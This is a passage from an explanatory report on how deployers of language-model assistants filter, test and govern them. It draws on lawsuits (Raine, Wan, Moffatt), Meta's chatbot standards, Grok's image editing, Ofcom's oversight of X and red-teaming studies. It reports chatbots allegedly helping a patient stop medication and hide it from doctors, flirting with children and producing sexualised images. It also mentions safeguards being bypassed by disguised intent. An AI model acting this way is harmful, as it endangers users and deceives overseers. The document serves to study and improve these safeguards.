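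A classifier that scores each message separately doesn't have this weakness, since it gives the five-hundredth message the same score it would have given the first. It could therefore catch a plainly dangerous answer late in a conversation, but it can't catch a series of answers that are each harmless alone. OpenAI also admitted that its classifiers sometimes underestimated how serious an answer was and let it through.

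A lawsuit against OpenAI provides some evidence about the size of the problem. The *First Amended Complaint*, written by the family's lawyers at Edelson PC, cites test results that OpenAI published with GPT-5. According to the complaint, the older GPT-4o scored 100% on requests for self-harm instructions when each test was a single prompt, but 73.5% when it was a conversation with several turns. Length may not explain all of the difference, because the longer tests could also have contained harder requests.

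OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (May 2026) described a partial remedy called safety summaries. A model trained for this writes short factual notes about earlier signs of danger, which ChatGPT can use in a later conversation if there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI keeps the notes only for a limited time. With a note from Monday, the pharmacy's assistant could respond to Thursday's request by asking how the customer was or passing him to a pharmacist.

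OpenAI reports the following improvements in its own tests, which imitated high-risk conversations.

| Where the risk appeared | Suicide and self-harm | Harm to others |
|---|---|---|
| Within one long conversation | 50% | 16% |
| Across several conversations, on GPT-5.5 Instant | 39% | 52% |

These figures are hard to interpret because OpenAI doesn't give the starting rates. A 50% improvement could mean that safe answers rose from 40% to 60%, or from 60% to 90%. The summaries scored 4.34 out of 5 for factual accuracy, so some presumably contained mistakes. A mistake could make ChatGPT respond too cautiously to someone who had given no cause for concern. In ordinary chats, OpenAI found that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries.

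A deployer could instead have its classifier reread the whole conversation each time a message arrives. In a conversation of 300 messages, the classifier would then process 45,150 messages in total instead of 300, about 150 times as many. Counting each customer's recent flags takes much less computation, but the count helps on Thursday only if Monday's message was flagged. Both the count and the summaries require the pharmacy to keep sensitive information about its customers, and neither works for someone who returns without logging in.

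### Harm that no category covers

In November 2022, Jake Moffatt's grandmother died, and Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. The chatbot answered that customers could apply for the reduction after travelling, within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to the airline's bereavement page, which ruled out claims after travel. Moffatt bought two flights and applied within a week, but didn't get the refund. An Air Canada representative later admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words".

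In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision, British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal awarded Moffatt C$650.88 in damages, plus interest and fees. Air Canada had argued that it wasn't liable for information from its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission" and held that the airline was responsible for everything on its website. It also found that Air Canada hadn't taken reasonable care to make the chatbot accurate, and that customers had no reason to check one part of the site against another.

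The chatbot may not have used a language model, since Air Canada didn't explain how it worked, but language models make the same kind of mistake. The answer was polite, relevant and wrong. None of the 13 categories in OpenAI's endpoint covers false information, and a lower threshold wouldn't help because nothing in the wording was suspicious. The same sentence would have been true at an airline that accepted late claims. Software would have to compare the answer with Air Canada's policy to catch the error. The airline could also have avoided it by having the chatbot quote the policy page.

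The decision leaves open how far a disclaimer could protect a deployer. Air Canada referred to its contract terms but didn't give the tribunal the relevant part, so that defence failed for lack of evidence. Other courts also don't have to follow a small-claims ruling. Still, a deployer would be unwise to expect another court to accept blaming the chatbot as a defence.

Sometimes a filter misses a harm only because nobody has written a category for it. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Faces Wrongful Death Lawsuit After ChatGPT Coached Epilepsy Patient off Medication* reports on a suit by the parents of Bowen Wan, a 31-year-old engineer. They allege that GPT-4o drew up a plan for her to stop taking her epilepsy medicine without her doctors' approval and urged her to hide the plan from them. She died in February 2026, and the medical examiner recorded the cause as sudden unexpected death in epilepsy. OpenAI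 called the case heartbreaking and said it had since discontinued the model. The allegations are unproven, and OpenAI had not answered the suit in court when the article appeared.

Nothing in the reported allegations suggests that Wan wanted to hurt herself, so the self-harm categories don't clearly apply. But an answer that helps someone stop a prescribed medicine is recognisable from its text, so a guard model could flag it if the deployer's policy included a rule against such answers. The pharmacy's pharmacists would probably think of that rule within an hour, whereas a company that supplies one general filter to thousands of businesses might never think of it.

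### What happens after a flag

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, died by suicide in April 2025 after months of conversations with ChatGPT. His parents, Matthew and Maria Raine, sued OpenAI that August. Their complaint alleges that OpenAI's moderation system flagged 377 of his messages for self-harm, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. It also alleges that the number of flagged messages rose from two or three per week in December 2024 to more than 20 per week by April 2025.

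The Raines allege that OpenAI stopped none of these conversations, although ChatGPT refuses requests for copyrighted text such as song lyrics. If their figures are right, the first two premises held hundreds of times, because the danger showed in the text and the classifier had a category for it. A more accurate classifier would mainly have produced more flags. A simple rule, such as sending a conversation to a trained person after ten flags in a week, would have required human review before April.

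The complaint also alleges that the last image Raine sent scored 0% for self-harm. A rule based only on the latest message would therefore have done nothing at that point, despite the earlier flags.

OpenAI's policy for such conversations is also in dispute. The complaint alleges that ChatGPT originally refused to discuss self-harm, but that in May 2024 OpenAI instructed it to give users space to feel heard and not to change the subject or end the conversation. Under such a policy, the application would not stop the conversation even if the classifier flagged it correctly.

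In a November 2025 court filing, OpenAI called the death a tragedy but denied that ChatGPT had caused it. Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025) reports OpenAI's claims that the chatbot had directed Raine to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it about recurring suicidal thoughts from years before he first used it. The company also argued that he had broken its terms of use and deliberately avoided the safeguards by disguising his intentions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI rejects ChatGPT's blame for teen's suicide*.

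The family's count of flags and OpenAI's count of referrals could both be correct. Directing someone to help is a reasonable first response to a flag, but if it has already failed dozens of times, the application needs another response. Disguised intentions could explain why a classifier missed some messages, but they are a weaker explanation for inaction on the messages it allegedly flagged. None of this establishes that a different response would have saved him, which is for a court to decide with evidence that outsiders don't have.

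The Superior Court of California's *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (2026), a February order, contains no such decision. The judge grouped the Raines' suit with 11 others, although the Raines objected, and paused all of them until a coordination judge was assigned. The Tech Justice Law Project, which represents some of the plaintiffs, reports in its *Case Update* that California's Judicial Council then ordered the cases to be coordinated in San Francisco. In May, National Law Review's *The AI Reckoning Has Arrived* (2026) listed basic legal questions that were still open, including whether ChatGPT is a product or, as OpenAI maintains, a service.

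More suits have followed. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reported that eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on a single day in October 2026.

The right response also depends on who is in danger. In August 2025, OpenAI said that when it detected a user planning to harm others, a small team reviewed the conversation and could ban the account or report an imminent threat to the police. It didn't report self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. A police visit could save someone's life, but it could also frighten a person who only wanted to talk. Because real emergencies are rare, many visits would be to people in no danger.

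The law doesn't yet give companies a clear answer. In suits over a mass shooting in Canada, OpenAI has argued that courts shouldn't hold it to the standard for psychotherapists, who must warn the authorities about a patient's credible threats (Field, 2026, *OpenAI Says It's Not A Therapist In Canadian Shooting Suits*). A deployer therefore has to decide for itself which flags a person will read, how quickly, and whom that person may contact.

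### What OpenAI has changed since

In an August 2025 statement, OpenAI promised parental controls and easier access to emergency services. It said it was exploring, but did not commit to, letting teenagers name a trusted contact whom ChatGPT could help them reach. The company introduced parental controls the following month and also began routing some sensitive conversations to a reasoning model, which takes longer to work out its answer. Routing gives the application a middle option between blocking a conversation and letting it continue unchanged.

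OpenAI also broadened what it treats as a crisis. In one of its examples, a user who has not slept for two nights says he is invincible and can drive day and night. He expresses no wish to hurt himself, and ChatGPT might have responded with friendly curiosity. OpenAI planned an update to make ChatGPT explain that going without sleep is dangerous and recommend rest.

The Decoder reports OpenAI's figures for a later update. The share of answers that met the company's standard rose from 77% to 91% for suicide-related conversations and from 50% to 97% for emotional dependence. Outside experts reviewed more than 1,800 answers and found 39% to 52% fewer problematic ones from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o. These are large improvements, but about one in eleven suicide-related test answers still fell short of the standard.

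OpenAI also claims more than 95% reliability in long, difficult conversations. That is a good result if it means that 95% of conversations contain no bad answer. But if it means that 95% of individual answers are acceptable, a conversation with 20 risky moments would contain one bad answer on average.

OpenAI now says that some of the conversations its systems flag go to detailed human review and others are dismissed as low risk. Users can appeal a ban. OpenAI describes most of these measures as part of ChatGPT, its own application. A pharmacy that only rents the model should not expect parental controls, safety summaries or trained reviewers to come with it, and would have to arrange its own.

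### When blocking does harm

One category in OpenAI's endpoint covers messages whose writers say they are harming themselves or intend to. A correct flag in this category identifies someone who needs help, whereas in other categories, such as threats, it usually identifies someone who is doing something wrong. If the pharmacy's filter correctly flagged and blocked 50 self-harm messages a day, its accuracy figures would count them all as successes, even though people who had asked for help had received an error message.

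The table shows how a block that simply ends the exchange would affect four of the pharmacy's customers.

| Customer | Effect of a block | Better response |
|---|---|---|
| A man writes that he wants to die | He may not try again | A crisis line number at once, and the offer of a person to talk to |
| A mother writes that her toddler has swallowed some tablets | She loses time in an emergency | The emergency number before anything else |
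| A hospice nurse asks how much of a strong painkiller is safe | Her patient waits | The leaflet's exact text, or a direct line to a pharmacist |
| A man asks for a prescription drug without a prescription | Very little | A block, with an explanation of how to see a doctor |

The filter can still detect all four messages, but the pharmacy needs to write four different responses and check that its output filter lets them through.

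The Raines want a stricter rule. Their suit asks that ChatGPT automatically end conversations when users discuss methods of suicide or self-harm, according to the Los Angeles Times (2025). This would stop the chatbot from supplying dangerous information, but it would also cut users off when they may have nobody else to talk to. OpenAI's approach, called "safe completions", is to leave out the unsafe detail and answer the rest as helpfully as possible. This keeps the person in the conversation, but the model must still leave out the detail after hundreds of messages, and OpenAI has admitted that its models sometimes fail to do so.

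Lawsuits are poor evidence for choosing between these policies. A family can sue over a conversation that went on too long, but someone helped by a supportive answer has no reason to sue, and it would be very hard to prove that an abrupt refusal contributed to a death. A deployer could depend less on the model by having ordinary software take over after a serious flag. The software would show a fixed message with the crisis line number and connect the user to a trained person, and the model would write nothing more about self-harm. This only works if a trained person is on duty.

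Wan's parents also want a firm limit, in their case on advice about prescription medicines. OpenAI says that more than 300 million people ask ChatGPT about health and wellness every week, so a complete ban on such advice would turn away many people with harmless questions, such as what to do about a missed tablet. A ban only on plans for stopping a prescribed medicine would block far fewer. A broad ban would be even less practical for a pharmacy, since advice about medicines is much of what its assistant is for.

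Professionals are a harder case, because the hospice nurse's question may be word for word what a person in danger would write. The assistant can't accept every claim to be a nurse, because people it refuses will soon make the same claim. The pharmacy could let nurses register their licence numbers and have the software check those numbers at login. The filter would still apply to unregistered nurses, so the page shown when it blocks a question should at least give a pharmacist's telephone number.

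## The argument that following guidance is enough, and what organisations do

The pharmacy's manager may decide that she doesn't need her own theory of filters or testing, because other people have already worked out what to do. She takes a published list of recommendations, such as OpenAI's, assigns each item to someone, and launches when every item is ticked off. This is a sensible way to start, because the people who write such lists have usually seen the mistakes already, and a small company can work through a list in a few weeks without hiring a red team. With a list, someone also does the dull jobs, such as adding a button for reporting a bad answer.

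But a fully ticked checklist shows the assistant's safety only if the list covers the harms this assistant can cause, the pharmacy has actually put each measure in place, and the measures work with its medicines and customers. The measures also have to keep working after launch, when nobody is going through the list any more.

### Harms that a general list leaves out

OpenAI's safety guide has no entry on limiting tools, so the pharmacy could follow every item and still have a refund tool that overpays. The omission is understandable, because OpenAI writes for thousands of businesses and a list for all of them can only cover what they have in common.

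A pilot scheme in Singapore gives some idea of how much applications differ. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of the government agency IMDA, had outside firms test 17 applications, and each deployer began by naming the risks it cared about most. The deployer of a service that checks messages for scams worried that fraudsters would get the service to label their messages authentic. The company behind a Malaysian customer-service chatbot worried about offending religious and racial sensitivities. For software that summarises medical reports, the foundation gives an example that no general guide would mention: an otherwise good summary of a colonoscopy report could be worthless if it left out the number of polyps.

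A deployer can fill gaps like these by writing its own rules, as the pharmacy's pharmacists would for children's doses, but those rules then have to be right.

### Meta's chatbot standards

In August 2025, Reuters reported on an internal Meta document, *GenAI: Content Risk Standards*. Its more than 200 pages defined which chatbot answers staff and contractors should treat as acceptable when they built and trained Meta's products. It permitted a chatbot to engage a child in conversations "that are romantic or sensual", according to the Reuters text in Global News' *Meta AI rules let bots hold ‘sensual’ chats with kids, report shows*. It also permitted a chatbot to make false statements if it added that they were untrue, and to write a paragraph arguing that Black people are less intelligent than white people.

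According to the document, Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff, including the chief ethicist, had approved these rules. Some of the other rules were cautious. For example, chatbots could not give definitive medical, legal or financial advice with phrases such as "I recommend".

Suppose a tester at Meta had got a chatbot to flirt with a child that spring, and had looked up the rule to see whether this was a failure. She would have had to record a pass. A guard model with the same text as its policy would have let the answer through, and a benchmark based on that text would have scored it as correct. A contractor rating training examples could have approved it, which would have trained the model to do it again. Matching results from all these checks would not have shown that the chatbot was safe, because they all relied on the same bad rule.

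Meta confirmed the document was genuine. Its spokesman, Andy Stone, said the passages about children were "erroneous and inconsistent with our policies" and that Meta had removed them. He also admitted that the company had enforced its ban on such conversations inconsistently. Meta had not revised other passages that Reuters asked about, and it declined to release the new version. Senator Markey's office complained in a letter that Meta had used the rules internally and revised them only after Reuters exposed them.

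Documents from a lawsuit suggest that Meta had enough people who could see the problem. New Mexico's attorney general sued the company over harm to children, and a court filing from January 2026 included messages in which safety staff objected to romantic chatbots. In January 2024, Meta's head of child safety policy wrote that he did not think it "advisable or defensible" to offer adults romantic characters under 18. Another employee wrote that staff had "pushed hard" for parental controls, but that the managers in charge of generative AI had refused, citing a decision by Mark Zuckerberg, the chief executive. Newsmax's *Meta CEO Zuckerberg OK'd Sex-Talking Bots for Minors* (2026) reports these messages.

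Meta accused the attorney general of cherry-picking and said the same documents show Zuckerberg directing that explicit chatbots should not be available to younger users and that adults should not be able to create romantic characters who are under 18. The filing contains no messages that Zuckerberg wrote, so its evidence of what he decided comes from other people's summaries.

NYU's *Meta Largely Fails to Protect Kids from AI Chatbots* reports that Damon McCoy, a New York University professor who was an expert witness for New Mexico, cited internal Meta tests in which the company's chatbots broke its content policies up to 67% of the time. Meta has said that it never launched the product in question. If so, red teaming stopped a release, which did not happen in any of the six public exercises that Feffer and colleagues studied. But a test of this kind counts only the answers that break the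 policy, so any answer the policy permits counts as a pass.

In January 2026 Meta suspended teenagers' access to its AI characters worldwide, saying that it was developing a new version for them. Expansión's *Meta cambia los permisos parentales* (2026) reports that Meta then lost the New Mexico case and was ordered to pay $375 million. The arguments it describes concerned sexual abuse and trafficking on Meta's social networks, so the verdict is not a ruling on the chatbot standards. In April Meta let parents see what their children discuss with its AI.

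The pharmacy could check its own policy for bad rules in an afternoon. Someone would write ten answers that the policy permits and show them, without explanation, to a pharmacist who has never read the policy. If she objects to an answer, the pharmacy should review the rule that permits it as well as the answer itself.

### Grok's image editing

xAI, the developer of Grok, the chatbot on Elon Musk's social network X, had an acceptable use policy that prohibited pornographic depictions of real people and the sexualisation of children. Yet in late 2025 and early 2026, X users could give Grok a photograph of someone and a few words and get back a picture of the same person undressed.

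Some of those people were children. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) cites the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate's figure of at least 23,000 images of child sexual abuse.

X first responded by warning its users. In a statement at the start of January, quoted in Indonesia Tribune's *Ofcom Investigates Elon Musk's X Over Grok AI Sexual Deepfakes* (2026), its safety team said that anyone who prompted Grok to make illegal content would face consequences. This treats the policy as a rule for users that X enforces after they break it. That might be enough for a company that only hosts what people upload, but X's own software was making the pictures. Evelyn Douek, who teaches law at Stanford, drew the same distinction when Reuters asked her about Meta's standards. She thought the legal question was still open, but that producing such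 material differs "morally, ethically and technically" from letting a user post it.

On 14 January X said it had "implemented technological measures" to stop the Grok account from editing pictures of real people to show them in revealing clothing, according to DW. The restriction applied to all users, including paying subscribers. X also limited image creation through that account to paying subscribers.

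The next day, The Washington Times (2026) noted several reports that the block wasn't working yet, and TechSpot mentioned reports that it was easy to bypass. Reports from the first day may only have caught a change that was still being rolled out. Reuters found that Grok continued to produce sexualised images of people even when users said that the subjects had not consented (*UK regulator reviews X’s compliance as Grok faces new restrictions*, 2026), which is harder to excuse.

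The policy seems to have failed partly because nobody connected it to this feature. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess the risks their services create. According to Vergnolle, X never assessed Grok in its three risk reports and rated child abuse material a "low risk item". Her article is an opinion piece by a researcher with a forthcoming study on the subject, and the regulators have not yet reached their own conclusions.

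The pharmacy has rules of this kind too. "Refund only unopened parcels" is in the system prompt, and for a while nothing else in the application enforced it. The manager could write beside each rule in the policy which part of the application stops someone from breaking it. Where the only entry is "the model should know", she can test that rule by sending a request it forbids.

### Measures that meet their target and miss the point

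Even a measure that is in use may achieve less than the person who ticked it off believes. In May 2026 X promised the UK communications regulator, Ofcom, that it would review reports of suspected terrorist and hate content within 24 hours on average, and at least 85% of them within 48 hours. In October, Ofcom (2026) announced that X's first quarterly figures met both targets, but it was still worried about how effectively X took illegal content down. The targets cover the speed of review, so a quick review counts towards them even if the reviewer wrongly leaves the post up.

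Ofcom also found that some pornography behind X's age gate was, in certain circumstances, available to accounts that had not proved their age. X has since fixed this. The gate was a real measure, and an auditor with a checklist would have been right to tick it, but it took an investigation with legal powers to find the gap.

These are measures for a social network, but tests of language models have the same weakness. The AI Verify Foundation gives the example of "faithfulness", a common score for how well an answer matches its source documents. It can mean that the source supports everything in the answer, or only that the source doesn't contradict it. A team could use either meaning and still complete a checklist item that reads "measure faithfulness". Suppose the pharmacy's assistant tells a customer to take her tablets with milk, and the leaflet doesn't mention milk. The answer fails under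 the first meaning and passes under the second.

Ofcom will examine X's figures for a year to see whether its measures keep working. It compares the figures with its own tests and has told X that it must at least maintain its present performance. Few deployers are monitored this closely. Their measures can stop working when the provider updates the model, the moderation scores shift, or the pharmacy starts to sell a medicine that nobody considered when writing the policy. With little effort, a deployer can put an expiry date on each tick in its checklist and cancel the affected ticks whenever the model, a tool or the range of medicines changes.

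### What deployers do when they test

Singapore's pilot is the closest look at how deployers test their applications. It began in February 2025 and paired 17 deployers, including banks, hospitals and an airport, with 16 specialist testing firms. About half of the organisations were in Singapore and the rest were in eight other jurisdictions. All but one of the applications were already live for at least some users. Twelve were for the deployers' own staff and five were for the public. In twelve of the 17, a person was involved before any action was taken.

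Seven of the 17 tests included red teaming, which wasn't limited to publicly accessible applications. One firm tried to make a manufacturer's internal assistant reveal trade secrets and its system prompt, because a dishonest employee could use the assistant to do a lot of damage. Most testers (13 or 14, as the report's table and text differ) let a language model judge at least some of the answers, usually with people checking its judgments.

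Participants spent so long deciding what to test that they had little time left for testing, and most used a few hundred cases. Even if 300 random cases produced no failures, the true failure rate could still be 1%, by the rule of three. Many of the tests took a total of 50 to 100 hours over two to four weeks, which a company like the pharmacy could manage. Finding realistic test data was the most common difficulty, and 13 of the 17 reported it.

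IMDA and the foundation chose not to see the results. That probably made it easier to recruit banks, but it means the pilot can't show how many applications failed or whether anyone repaired them. It can't show how common testing is either, because every participant had agreed to be tested. The pilot is most useful as a record of testing methods, and IMDA drew on it for its Starter Kit.

In *Organization Matters*, Ren, Cheon and Li (2025) interviewed 17 people in China who red-team generative AI or work closely with those who do. Some worked in technology companies, some in universities and a few on government projects. Most interviews lasted about 45 minutes.

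Eleven people described red teaming that began only after developers had built the software, and four described it happening just before release. By then, serious flaws are expensive to fix. One tester recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the red team should let the defenders win to avoid trouble later. Another said his team broke into the back end of weather-forecasting software and paused the sensors that fed the AI, a flaw the defenders could not repair. He said their superiors "were furious" and ordered them to stop.

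Several of the interviewees worked from lists. A tester at a social media company checked whether its chatbot used banned keywords, and his four-person team divided the list among themselves. An outside expert on a government chatbot received four or five thousand sensitive terms, compiled by government agencies and firms that monitor the internet, and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat them. Testers can finish a list like that, which is probably part of its appeal. But checking for forbidden words would not reveal that a chatbot had recommended a wrong dose, because the error doesn't involve any of those words.

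A company that makes a chatbot for psychological therapy did better. When someone testing it showed signs of distress, the team arranged an in-person conversation and, if necessary, a counsellor. The engineer who described this regarded it as a duty to people who were helping the company.

The 17 interviews are evidence that these pressures exist, but not of how common they are. Ren and colleagues recruited participants through social networks and then through those participants' acquaintances, and more than half had less than a year's experience. Some of the paper's counts are out of 17 and others out of 15. The keyword lists may also be due in large part to Chinese regulation, but managers' reluctance to hear bad news a week before launch probably isn't.

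Larger counts exist, but they are limited evidence of what organisations do. The 2025 AI Agent Index, a catalogue of 30 AI agents that researchers compiled from public information and correspondence with developers, found that most developers publish little about safety testing. A company may test without publishing the results, so this finding measures what customers can find out rather than how much testing developers do. In a survey by Applause, about a third of respondents reported practices such as red teaming. Applause sells software testing, so it has an interest in a low figure, and "red teaming" can mean anything from two weeks of attacks to a nightly script. The true share could therefore be well above or below a third.

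### Why companies lean on one practice

People in the field offer several explanations for why a company relies on one practice and neglects the others. The evidence for some of these explanations is much better than for the rest.

| Explanation | What it favours | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| A filter is quick to switch on | Moderation | Plausible, but nobody here measured it |
| Buyers want to see a test report | Red teaming and benchmarks | Indirect, from the Singapore pilot |
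| A completed checklist satisfies regulators and auditors | Written guidance | First-hand, from a few interviews |
| The provider has already tested the model | No test of the application | Indirect |
| A late finding delays the launch | Testing that finds little | First-hand, from interviews; also alleged of Meta |

The best evidence is for the checklist. An engineer at an online shopping company told Ren and colleagues that safety violations were common in the industry and that regulators were unlikely to single her employer out. The company therefore aimed to be "the second least" compliant. She reasoned that the safest company would give its customers a worse experience, and the least compliant would attract the regulator. If other managers think the same way, guidance with light enforcement sets a level that companies try to stay just above. This is one engineer's account of one company,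 although she seems unlikely to have made it up.

There is also first-hand evidence of delay, and the make-up of the teams makes the problem worse. One project in the study had six junior red teamers and seventeen senior engineers. On another, the whole red team was four part-time interns. An intern who finds a flaw in the architecture three days before launch is in a weak position to insist that it be fixed.

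The evidence that buyers influence companies' safety work is weaker. Five of the applications in the Singapore pilot were products intended for other businesses, and participants asked for an accreditation scheme, so some of them evidently expected a certificate to be valuable. But this doesn't show that any buyer chose a product because of a test report, or that any company did more testing and less filtering to get one.

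Filters are easy to add. A developer can connect OpenAI's free moderation endpoint in a day, and X introduced a block within weeks of the outcry over Grok. Everyone in the industry seems to believe that this ease is why companies stop at filters, but the examples don't prove it. Companies may add a filter first and do the rest later.

The same is true of trust in the provider's testing. The AI Verify Foundation says that most work on AI testing concerns models rather than the applications built around them, and it made testing the application a condition of the pilot. This shows where the effort goes, but not whether deployers skip their own tests because they trust the provider's. Someone would have to ask them, and the interviews didn't cover this.

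### What the law singles out

When a law names a practice, companies have a strong reason to adopt it and a weaker reason to adopt related practices. It matters a good deal which practice the law names and who the law applies to.

The UK's Online Safety Act covers the Grok account on X, but Ofcom said it could not investigate illegal images that people made in the separate Grok app, because of gaps in how the Act treats chatbots. The company could therefore face a penalty for an image on X but not for the same image in the app. The company, now called SpaceXAI, restricted the app anyway after Ofcom approached it, first blocking images of real people in revealing attire and later stopping UK users from making or viewing pornography there. As of its October update, Ofcom had not decided whether X had broken the law.

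The EU has gone further. Since the start of December 2026 it has banned AI tools that make or alter sexually explicit images to show an identifiable person without their consent, according to Axadle's *EU Ban on Sexualized AI Deepfakes Takes Effect*. A company can't comply by having a policy or by quickly removing images after they are shared. Vergnolle asks whether Europe needed another rule or needed to enforce the ones it had, since X already had a duty to assess its risks. Europe could do both, but a ban is easier to check than a duty to assess risks.

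California's SB 243 took effect in January 2026 and applies to operators of companion chatbots, which are meant to meet people's social needs over many conversations. As passed in 2025, it requires operators to have a protocol for preventing content about suicide and self-harm, and to publish the details. The step it spells out is a message referring the user to a crisis service. That is a reasonable minimum, but the Raine case suggests that a company could send the message every time and still not do enough.

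SB 243 does not cover chatbots that a business uses only for customer service, so the pharmacy is probably exempt, although some of its customers write that they want to die. *Google is helping write AI chatbot safety laws* (McQue, 2026) reports that technology companies are trying to shape state chatbot rules to exempt some of their main products. California and New York both enacted child-safety legislation on AI in October 2026, according to *AI Agents Child Safety Sparks Laws and Lawsuits* (Mills, 2026), so an operator should check the current text before relying on the 2025 version.

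Since August 2025, Article 55 of the EU AI Act has required companies to evaluate their models, including by "conducting and documenting adversarial testing", which is red teaming or something very close to it. Companies can't comply by testing alone, because they must also assess and reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and keep the model secure.

Article 55 binds only providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", meaning the most capable models, whose failures could do harm on a large scale. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this class if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The pharmacy rents its model and has no duties under Article 55. Its provider may have them, and would then have to test the model for dangers to society at large. But the provider can meet all of Article 55's requirements without anyone having tested how the pharmacy's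 assistant answers a question about a child's dose.
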